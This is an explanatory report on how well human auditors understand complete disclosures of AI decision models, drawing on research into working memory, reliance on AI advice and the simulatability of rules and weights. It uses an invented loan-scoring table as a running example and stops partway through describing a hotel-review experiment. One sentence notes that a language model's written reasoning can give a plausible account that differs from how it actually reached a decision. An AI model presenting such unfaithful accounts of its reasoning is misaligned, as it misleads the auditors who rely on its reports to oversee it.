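# How well human auditors understand complete disclosures of how AI models decide

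## What a complete disclosure contains and what auditors do with it

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, bail or a job interview. Most of these models learned their rules from records of past cases. Nobody wrote the rules out beforehand, so an auditor has to examine the finished model to judge whether it decides acceptably. The auditor may work for a regulator, an outside firm or the developer. A doctor or loan officer who uses a model wants to get the case right. According to *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), an auditor wants to establish whether the model's decisions and errors conform to laws and regulations.

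A developer could give auditors a complete disclosure, either voluntarily or because the law requires an explanation. Such a disclosure accurately states every input the model uses, how much each one counts, and how the model combines them into a decision. Whether an auditor can judge the model from this information depends on the auditor as much as on the document. Researchers have tested this by showing people all or part of a model and recording what they could then do.

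### A disclosure that fits on a page

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant on four facts. They resemble the inputs of real credit scores. The American company FICO builds its scores with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the company gave ease of interpretation as a reason for the choice. The complete disclosure of the invented score looks like this:

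| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 50 |
| Average age of the applicant's accounts | +2 per year |
| Accounts in good standing | +3 each |
| Debt ratio (share of available credit in use) | −0.4 per percentage point |
| Late payments in the past two years | −12 each, or −24 each if the debt ratio is above 50% |
| Decision | approve at 45 or more |

The numbers attached to the four facts are weights, which measure how much each input changes the output. The line on late payments also contains an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An applicant with accounts averaging six years, four of them in good standing, a debt ratio of 30% and one late payment scores 50 + 12 + 12 − 12 − 12 = 50 and gets the loan. With a debt ratio of 60%, the same applicant scores 50 + 12 + 12 − 24 − 24 = 26 and does not get it. Half of the 24-point drop comes directly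 from the higher debt ratio, and half comes from the late payment, which now counts double.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also uses weights to turn inputs into outputs. Its inputs are pieces of text, and its complete disclosure is a list of billions of weights and the arithmetic that connects them. Developers of "open-weight" models already publish this. An auditor who read one weight per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to read a billion of them, and would learn little, because a single weight in such a model has no plain meaning such as "12 points per late payment."

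In both cases, the disclosure must be accurate before a failure to understand the model can be blamed on the reader. The loan table is accurate because it is the model. A language model's written reasoning may not be, since a plausible account of a decision can differ from the process that produced the decision.

### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton found that people who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person could take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet,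 but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which include language models.

The loan score is simulatable and decomposable. Its table contains nothing about training, which a complete disclosure in the sense used here need not cover because it describes only how a model decides. The terminology is not quite settled. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the procedure by which a model produces its output, which is closer to what a disclosure contains.

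Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a long chain of yes-or-no questions) may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, because a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. Lipton therefore disagrees with researchers who treat linear models and decision trees as inherently transparent and neural networks as inherently opaque, as many do. Belle and Papantonis agree that people cannot work through a very large number of simple rules in their heads, and add that a neural network with no hidden layers, which amounts to a weighted sum, could be simple enough to work through.

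A balanced decision tree with about a thousand endpoints needs only ten questions to settle one application, so an auditor could trace any single decision in a minute and still have no view of the other thousand paths. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work a single output requires. The second may be enough to check one refusal, but an auditor needs the first to judge the lender's policy.

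Even a short list of accurate weights can mislead someone who reads them one at a time. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk tend to get vaccinated, so if no other input identifies them, vaccination becomes a proxy for high risk and appears to raise it. The weight describes the model accurately, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that vaccines make flu more likely.

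### Predicting an output, catching an error, finding a fault

An auditor with the loan table might try to do three quite different things, and experiments often run them together.

One task is to predict what the model will decide for a given applicant. Auditors need only the table and some arithmetic to do this, and simulatability is usually measured by how well people do it.

Another task is to catch an error in a single case. The model approves the applicant who scores 50, and the auditor has to say whether that is a mistake, which depends on whether the applicant will repay.

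The third is to find a fault in the model as a whole. Suppose the applicant with the 60% debt ratio owes 6,000 against a credit limit of 10,000, then asks the bank to raise the limit to 20,000 and gets it. The debt ratio falls to 30% without any repayment, the score rises from 26 to 50, and the lender approves the loan. The model followed its rule correctly both times, so the fault is in the rule. Lipton describes people improving real credit ratings in this way without becoming any better able to pay.

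A model can have such a fault and still predict well. Lipton retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Checking each prediction against the records would not have revealed the problem, but an auditor who knew some medicine might have noticed it from the model's weight on asthma.

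Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 human studies and found that they measured people's understanding of the right answers to the task, the model's outputs, or the model's errors. An explanation, meaning any account of why a model gave an output, is derived from the model, so it can improve a reader's knowledge of the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues show that an explanation cannot improve knowledge of the right answers or the model's errors unless the reader brings some knowledge of the task. The same limit applies to a complete disclosure, which gives the model's full decision rule. For example, studying the loan table alone will not show a reader who repays loans. Real readers do know something about debt or illness, so the practical question is whether the disclosure helps them use that knowledge.

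The distinction matters because two explanations can help people predict a model equally well but differ in how well they help people catch its errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs and was right three times in four. Some participants predicted the AI's answer, while others made the judgment themselves with its advice. The explanation was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or a set of four similar plates. Participants predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. But when the AI gave wrong advice, people deciding for themselves were right 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the ingredient lists. Testing prediction alone would have missed this difference. Buçinca and colleagues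 suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported experiments with 3,800 people. Participants were best at predicting a model's output when it had few inputs and they could see its weights, but seeing the weights made them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

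The evidence therefore needs sorting by task. Research on working memory, and experiments in which people predict a model's outputs from its weights or rules, are relevant to prediction. Experiments with component scores and written reasons mostly measure whether people catch errors in single cases. Only experiments that ask people to judge the model itself can establish whether disclosure exposes a bad rule. Work on shorter summaries, and on AI assistants that read a disclosure for the auditor, covers more than one task, and success at one task is no evidence of success at the others.

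### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on single errors give people an AI's answer and record whether they follow or override it. Overreliance means accepting the answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Many studies also report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, which can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

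Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A group of people sees its answers, first without an explanation and then with one. The averages are invented:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 75 | 52.5 (70%) | 60 (80%) |
| Wrong answers followed, of 25 | 15 (60%) | 18.75 (75%) |
| Wrong answers overridden, of 25 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 62.5 | 66.25 |

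*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) divides correct decisions into right AI answers that people followed and wrong ones that they overrode. Here the explanation raised accuracy by 3.75 points even though people caught fewer errors, because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%, higher than people scored with or without the explanation. Accuracy becomes a more misleading measure of how well people catch errors as models improve. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, one extra percentage point of agreement with its right answers offsets a 19-point drop in the rate at which people catch its wrong ones.

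In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate judgments from the photographs and from the technical details, with a written explanation for each verdict. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The fall in overriding is less certain, because chance could account for the differences across the experiment's four displays, although the separate judgments, considered on their own, did reduce overriding significantly.

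"Overreliance" has a second meaning, which can reverse the conclusion about whether people rely on an AI too much. Schoeffer and colleagues say people over-rely if, across all cases, they follow the AI more often than it is right. In the invented example, people without the explanation follow 67.5 answers out of 100, fewer than the 75 that are right, so by this definition they rely too little, even though they accept 15 wrong answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute such contradictions to a definition that mixes two failings: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it about as often as is sensible but in the wrong cases.

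To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a perfectly rational person could reach by choosing, case by case, between the human's own answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score that person could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real participant did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second score and the participant's actual score is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

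That calculation requires people's unaided answers, which many experiments lack. A rougher measure of discernment is the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. In the invented example, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. In the used-car experiment, it was 11.6 points for the group that saw least and 12.8 for the group that saw most. The additional material made people follow the advice more often, but they told right advice from wrong about as well as before.

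Many researchers now collect people's unaided answers first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It lets researchers distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because many real decisions involve no independent first judgment and because people may cling to their first guess. An auditor who receives a decision and its disclosure together also sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

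Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited novices, many of them crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Professional auditors have more training, more time and more at stake, so the novices' scores are a better guide to how well an ordinary reader understands a disclosure than to how much an expert could learn from one.

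## How many interacting factors a person can consider at once

An auditor studying the loan table has to keep one part of it in mind while working on another. This relies on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it. When a task requires holding more than that, people lose track, so a reader could fail to understand even an accurate disclosure. How soon this happens depends on what counts as one item and on whether the reader can take the items one at a time or has to relate them to each other.

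### Seven items or four

People who hear a string of random digits once can usually repeat about seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, concluded that this limit depends far more on the number of items than on how much information each one carries. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. If memory were limited to 23 bits, people would remember only two or three words picked at random from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each, but 23 binary digits (zeros and ones), which carry one bit each. They actually remembered about five words and about nine binary digits.

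Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one. Someone learning Morse code hears each dot and dash separately, then begins to hear letters, and later whole words. An experienced operator remembers much more of a message than a beginner does, but in the same number of chunks.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, described Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and put the real limit at three to five chunks. People can exceed this limit when they can silently repeat or group the material. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study by Chen and Cowan that prevented silent repetition and found that people recalled about three chunks, whether the lists contained single words or word pairs they had already learned.

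Other researchers still get estimates close to seven, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, investigated why. They compared two tasks. In one, a computer flashes an array of coloured squares for about an eighth of a second, then shows the array again, and the viewer says whether a marked square has changed colour. A simple formula corrects the score for guessing:

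capacity = number of squares × (share of changes noticed + share of unchanged squares recognised − 1)

With eight squares, someone who is right 75% of the time on both counts has a capacity of 8 × 0.5 = 4. In the other task, people first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square. A figure combining up to eight of these features then appears, usually for five seconds, and they press all the matching keys. This task gives estimates of six or seven.

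Cowan had suspected that long viewing times inflate such estimates by letting people form chunks. This was true of the squares. When Morra and colleagues showed 50 adults the squares for five seconds, the estimate rose from 4.2 to about 7.5 with the largest arrays, and several participants said they had grouped the colours into national flags or football shirts. But viewing time made no significant difference to the estimates from the key-pressing task, if the researchers' assumptions about how often people looked at each figure were right.

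Estimated capacity differed between the two tasks. With a statistical method that allows for lapses of attention, adults' estimated capacity was 6.5 on the keys and 5.6 on briefly shown squares, and 15-year-olds' was 5.3 and 4.4. Morra and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doing the squares task use one unit of capacity on a mental procedure, such as rehearsing where the squares were, though a different analysis of the adults put the gap nearer two units. If the suggestion is right, working on information draws on the same capacity as holding it, so an auditor comparing two factors has less capacity left for the others.

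### Which number belongs to which factor

The number of items a person can remember does not measure how well they remember the way those items fit together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, measured memory for items separately from memory for their positions. In each of two experiments, 20 students saw lists of two to eight words, one word at a time, each in its own frame on the screen. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and on most trials the student picked the word that had been there from several candidates. These often included other words from the list and words that had not been on it.

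Students made more errors with longer lists, almost entirely because they chose a word that was on the list but from the wrong frame. Oberauer estimated memory for positions and memory for words separately, and found that memory for positions declined clearly as lists grew, while memory for words changed little. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits how many bindings, or links between an item and its place or partner, people can maintain. Long-term memory may preserve the words themselves.

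By the same reasoning, an auditor who looked away from the loan table might remember that it contained a 12, a 3 and something about debt, but mistakenly link the 3 to late payments. Printing the table solves that problem, because each number stays next to its input. It helps less when the auditor is working out what several lines imply together. Oberauer argues that people need temporary bindings to build any new mental structure, and that this is why working-memory scores predict reasoning ability so well.

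### Relating several variables

*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) provides the most direct evidence on interactions. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data used in the experiment. In each problem, they saw bar graphs of invented data on an everyday topic and had to complete a description of the graphs correctly. For example, the graphs might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. The hardest problems involved five variables.

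In the loan table, the late-payment penalty doubles at high debt ratios, which is a two-way interaction. If the lender limited the doubling to applicants whose accounts average less than five years old, the interaction would be three-way. If the doubling also required fewer than three accounts in good standing, the interaction would be four-way, and anyone working out an applicant's penalty for a late payment would have to consider the other three facts as well.

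Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people normally cope with a complicated problem by splitting it into parts, which is hard to do with an interaction. In the three-way version of the loan rule, suppose half of the applicants with high debt ratios have young accounts. An auditor who ignored account age would find that applicants with high debt ratios lose an average of 18 points for a late payment. But half of them lose 24 points and half lose 12, so the average is wrong for every one of them.

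The researchers also separated the complexity of a problem from its length. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed eight bars. They compared it with two separate two-way interactions, which also needed eight bars in total, and kept the amount of text as similar as they could. They matched four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way. Participants had about as much to read on both sides of each comparison, but the higher-order interaction required them to consider more of it together.

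Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the study, reports that their confidence also fell and that after the harder problems they made remarks such as "I kept losing information." Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* describes the adult limit as four entities related in a single decision, compared with two for most two-year-olds and three for most five-year-olds.

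A study of thirty people doing one kind of problem cannot establish that the limit is exactly four for every task. The participants also had to describe each pattern in a sentence, which may be harder than using the pattern. But they had relevant experience, and they could consult the graphs, so forgetting the data probably does not explain their failure.

People can register more than four factors if they do not have to relate them, though only roughly. Miller describes an experiment in which listeners rated tones on six attributes, each with five possible values. Their ratings could reliably distinguish only about 150 of the 15,625 possible tones. That is a little over two levels per attribute, roughly "high" and "low."

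People can miss a relationship they weren't asked to look for, even in very little data. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people bar graphs of four or six values for 15 seconds. Each graph contained something implausible, such as a child who got shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. Between 44% and 58% of viewers missed the oddity when the layout separated the relevant bars, compared with between 0% and 32% when it placed them together. The graph disappeared before people answered, so some may have noticed the oddity and forgotten it, but forgetting alone would not explain why the layout mattered so much. Four values allow six comparisons between pairs, and Boger and Franconeri suspect that people may make only one comparison at a time. An auditor who does not know where a fault lies may likewise miss it if the relevant lines of the disclosure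 are not next to each other.

### Counting the interactions in a model

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of inputs. With eight inputs, a model has eight separate weights. Each input can pair with seven others, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible two-way interactions. Larger combinations add many more:

| Inputs in the term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
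| Possible terms | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

Eight inputs allow 255 possible terms (2⁸ − 1), because each input is either in a term or not, and a term needs at least one input. Of these, 93 involve five or more inputs, the level at which Halford's participants were guessing. A real model may use only a few of its possible terms. The loan score, for example, has four inputs and 15 possible terms but uses five (four weights and one interaction).

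The limits of working memory give little reason to think that people can't understand a long disclosure of an additive model, which has weights but no interactions, because an auditor can judge each factor separately. If a late payment lowers every applicant's score by 12 points, the auditor can decide whether that is defensible, make a note and go on to the next factor. A model with 200 factors takes longer to read, but the auditor doesn't have to remember the other 199 while judging one. To score an applicant, the auditor only needs to keep a running total.

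Some questions about an additive model involve several lines at once. To find out whether ten small penalties together put one group at a disadvantage, for example, an auditor needs to do a calculation with data about the applicants. A weight can also be misleading when read on its own, as Lipton's flu example showed.

The argument is stronger for a model with many interactions, although an auditor can still do a lot on paper. The auditor can calculate one applicant's score by following the steps, and can also divide an interaction into cases. If eight inputs each have two values, the effect of one input could differ across the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the other seven, and the auditor could check them one by one. Each additional two-valued input doubles the number of cases. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* defines the limit on relational thinking as the number of variables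 a person can grasp at once without chunking or this kind of segmentation, so the limit does not rule out slower methods.

But even with all the numbers on the page, an auditor who has checked 128 cases still has to describe the overall pattern. A finding such as "the lender penalises late payments most heavily when people with new accounts are also in debt" relates several variables, and Halford's participants struggled to put such relationships into words.

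Overloaded readers may not realise that they have left something out. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. The experiment did not test this, but it could happen with the loan table. An applicant might have accounts averaging ten years, four accounts in good standing, a debt ratio of 60% and one late payment. An auditor who forgot the interaction would calculate 50 + 20 + 12 − 24 − 12 = 46 and expect an approval. The actual score is 34, so the lender refuses the loan. Experiments in which people predict a model's outputs could measure how often they make such mistakes with real models.

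### What practice can change

A defender of full disclosure could reply that professional auditors would learn to group factors into larger chunks, much as bakers treat "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. A credit specialist might think of an applicant with few accounts, all of them recent, as having a "thin file," and so handle two inputs as one.

Miller reports an experiment in which the psychologist Sidney Smith taught people to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers. In groups of three, for instance, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so the 18 digits 101000100111001110 become 504716. Twenty people each studied one such scheme for five or ten minutes. All the schemes increased the number of binary digits people could repeat, but by less than the researchers had expected. Miller thought translation has to become almost automatic, or people lose the next group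 while working on the last one. Smith then practised at length himself and learned to repeat about 40 binary digits after one presentation.

This is good evidence that practice can increase how much a person remembers, but Smith did not have to work out how the digits affected one another. Combining factors into one chunk can also obscure how they interact. If high debt counts for more when accounts are new, but not when they are few, an auditor who thinks of both cases only as "thin files" will miss the difference.

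Halford and colleagues' results also suggest that general expertise has limits, since their participants knew how to read interactions and still failed at five variables. But the data were invented, so the participants had no familiar patterns to use as chunks, whereas a credit specialist would recognise some of the patterns in a lender's model. The specialist's advantage would probably be smallest where the model had learned a combination that people in the industry had never noticed, which is also where an audit could be most useful.

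No participant in these experiments had months to practise with a disclosed model, so the idea that auditors could learn to read a model's interactions as familiar units rests mainly on an analogy with telegraph operators and people who memorised digits.

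## How well people predict a model whose weights or rules they can see

Psychologists studied how people use weighted information decades before anyone audited a machine-learned model. In a multiple-cue experiment, a person predicts an outcome from several clues in each of many cases, usually learning the right answer after each one. The clues are imperfect, and some predict the outcome better than others. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), a network of judgment researchers, Smedslund ran an early study of this kind in 1955, and groups in the United States and Sweden began large research programmes in the 1960s.

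The experimenter can tell participants how much each clue counts, as a developer could tell an auditor a model's weights. The comparison is imperfect because the loan score always follows its table, while outcomes in these experiments depend partly on chance. Even a participant who uses the weights perfectly will therefore make some wrong predictions.

### Telling people the weights

In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992), 133 students used clues to predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later they received one of several kinds of feedback, or none, and did the task again. Students who learned how the clues related to the outcome predicted better than those who received no feedback. Learning how they themselves had used the clues did not help, either alone or combined with that information.

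Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, got a less encouraging result from a much larger group. Each of 972 students saw 300 figures on a screen and predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow. The two clues were the figure's shape (square or triangle) and the direction of the bars it was made of (vertical or horizontal). All the students saw the correct answer after each prediction. Some also saw the weight of each clue, from 0 (useless) to 1 (always correct), for five seconds every 10 or 20 trials. Others saw the weights implied by their own predictions, both sets of weights, or the percentage of their predictions that were correct.

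None of these messages systematically changed how often students predicted correctly. In one version of the task, one clue was useless and the other had a weight of about 0.6. Anyone who always followed the useful clue would have been right 82% of the time. In the last 100 trials, students without extra messages were right 74% of the time, and students who kept seeing the clues' weights were right 73% to 75%.

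Seeing the weights had mixed effects on a finer measure, how consistently students chose the likelier arrow for each combination of clues, though Castellan's summary is that the weights made performance worse. When both clues were useful, students who saw weights were less consistent in the first 200 trials than students who saw only their percentage correct. When one clue was useless, they were more consistent, and Castellan concluded that it is worth reminding people to ignore a useless clue.

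The messages may have failed because they gave the size of each weight but not which arrow a square or a set of vertical bars favoured. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, ran three experiments to find out why extra feedback usually helps people predict quantities, such as baseball wins, but often fails or does harm when they predict categories, such as left or right. They found that this feedback could also help with categories if it let people work out which category each clue favoured. Castellan also describes an experiment by Hammond in which people gained nothing from a correlation coefficient that summarised a curved relationship, but did better when they saw the relationship as a graph or read a description of it. The loan table avoids both problems because it shows that late payments lower the score and by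 how many points.

### Adding the clues up

Once the people in Weston and colleagues' experiments knew which way each clue pointed, they seemed to add the clues together, although the task did not work that way. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) describe adding as a general tendency in deliberate judgment, when people have limited capacity and consider clues one after another. If a problem requires a different combination, people's additive shortcuts can be surprisingly accurate, but they do not consistently combine the information correctly until someone presents the problem in an additive form.

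It is unclear whether people simplify because they are overloaded. *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments* (Slovic and Brehmer, 1980) tested whether the strain of combining several clues makes people treat a curved relationship as a straight line. Its three experiments varied the number of clues and did not support the idea.

People who have seen enough cases can still judge well when clues interact, apparently because they compare a new case with similar ones they remember. An auditor reading a disclosure for the first time has no such memories.

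A reader who adds up the loan table but forgets its interaction will still predict the correct score for every applicant who has either no late payments or a debt ratio of 50% or less. This reader could therefore get full marks on a short test. To check whether someone understands an interaction, a tester has to include cases where it changes the answer.

### Knowing one's own weights

An auditor who predicts from memory instead of consulting the table may depart from the stated weights without noticing. Research on self-insight asks whether people know how they weigh information. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the usual test as a comparison between a model the researcher infers statistically from a person's judgments and a model the person describes. A mismatch may mean that the person lacks insight, that the statistical estimate is poor, or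 that the person described their weighting poorly.

Many psychologists came to believe that people can judge well without knowing how they do it. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) examines how to measure this insight. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that also described their colleagues' policies. The doctors were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had inferred from their decisions.

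Lagnado and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, reached the opposite conclusion in three experiments with four clues. Their new measures of what people knew included asking them during the task how well each clue predicted the outcome and how important they found it. Participants learned to predict well, and they accurately described both the clues and their own use of them. The small number of clues may have helped, but the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures. People can probably keep track of how they use four simple clues, but there is less reason to expect this of someone weighing many considerations in a real case.

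### Following written rules

In multiple-cue experiments, people have to combine the clues in their heads, but researchers who study machine-learned models often show participants the whole rule. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of rules like those a learning program might produce. The rules were about the tastes and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so nobody could use prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien is sad if it is a weekend and raining, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables and candy, or spices. Participants saw the rules, some facts about one alien and a recommended meal or medicine, and judged whether the recommendation followed. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452, excluding almost all the others for failing practice questions.

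Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated this with 900 recruits, analysed 367 of them, and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves, and in the other they said whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one fact about the alien changed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term "forward simulation" for predicting a model's output on a given case and "counterfactual simulation" for predicting its output if that case were different.

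Both teams estimated how much longer people took to reach a right answer as the rules became more complex. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions:

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 seconds | +1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 seconds | +5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | +2.1 to 2.4 seconds | +0.9 to 1.9 seconds (could be chance) |
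| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to 15.3 seconds | −7.9 to 13.0 seconds |

A new concept is a term such as "sad" that is defined on one line as "weekend and raining" and used on another. People were faster when the rules spelled out "weekend and raining" each time, although both teams had expected names to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. They call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but Miller's chunks are units a person already knows. Participants were seeing each concept for the first time, so its name gave them one more thing to look up.

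Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found that no kind of complexity had a significant effect on the share of right answers. Narayanan and colleagues found a few effects, in different directions. In the medicine version, people made more mistakes as the rules got longer. They made fewer as the number of new concepts rose, perhaps because harder rules made them concentrate. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had removed people who struggled with the practice questions, who made up more than half of the recruits in Lage and colleagues' experiments. The longest rule sets had only about ten lines. The results show that careful readers can apply a short set of rules correctly if they take more time over the harder ones, but not whether they could do the same with hundreds of lines.

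The type of question mattered more for accuracy. Lage and colleagues' participants did significantly worse when asked what would happen if a fact changed than when asked for a plain prediction, although guessing would have got half of the what-if questions right. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of those for a plain prediction in the medicine version, and less than a fifth in the food version. Auditors often need to ask what-if questions. For example, to check whether a lender treats men and women alike, an auditor might ask whether a refused applicant would have got the loan if the applicant's sex alone had been different.

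### Working through the arithmetic

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to run three kinds of model by hand on inputs of two to five unnamed numbers. The decision tree was shown as a flow chart. The logistic regression was a worksheet on which people multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results, and converted the total to a number between 0 and 1. They answered yes if that number was more than 0.5. The small neural network was a series of similar worksheets, with one page for each layer.

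After running a model once, people saw the same case with one input slightly changed and gave the new output. They could look at their earlier working but had no blanks in which to redo it. The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people who had passed a simple addition test and said that they had tried their best:

| Model | Right on the first case | Right on the changed case | Right on both |
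|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People got more than a third of the answers wrong for the logistic regression, even though it had at most five inputs and no interactions, and they could see every weight. The limits of working memory do not explain this well, because the worksheet let people take one step at a time and write down each result. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task. The decimals and the final conversion probably also caused slips that would be less common with the loan table's whole numbers. A spreadsheet would prevent these slips, but an auditor who uses one may learn the output without seeing what produced it.

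On the changed case, people did no better than chance with the neural network. The decision tree was as easy to predict on the changed case as on the original, perhaps because a reader can find the one question in a flow chart that the change affects. In a neural network, changing one input can alter every later step of the calculation.

Slack and colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the number of operations a reader has to perform. They counted every calculation and yes-or-no comparison a computer makes when it runs the model on a case. In one example tree, a case that went through five branches took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. The measure therefore depends on the case as well as the model, as Lipton had suggested it should when someone only wants to check a single output.

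People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on one neural network. They also made more errors with decision trees that required more operations. Errors showed no clear trend within the other two kinds of model, which covered a narrower range of operations. People consistently failed to get both answers right for the largest neural networks, which required more than 100 operations. Slack and colleagues could not tell whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused these failures, because they tested no other kind of model that required as many operations.

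### Whether readers learn how a model behaves

People can predict a model's output correctly without using the disclosure. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested a classifier that names birds in images and counted people as successful whenever they chose the same species as the model, even if the model was wrong. Someone who recognises the bird can therefore match the model whenever it is right without learning how it works. One way to check for this is to have people predict first without the explanation and then with it, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did with both people and language models. Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people because human experiments are hard to run on a large scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also predict correctly without using the explanation, so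 their success is weak evidence that it would help a human auditor.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided much of this problem by having models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do poorly. People are right about 60% of the time, while a linear model with a weight for each word was right 88% of the time. In one review, the highlighted words "My" and "family" pushed a model's verdict towards fake.

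Each of the 173 participants spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they would not forget what they had learned. For each review, they guessed the model's prediction, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that prediction, watching the confidence change as they typed. One group also saw the words highlighted according to their weights, but only during training.

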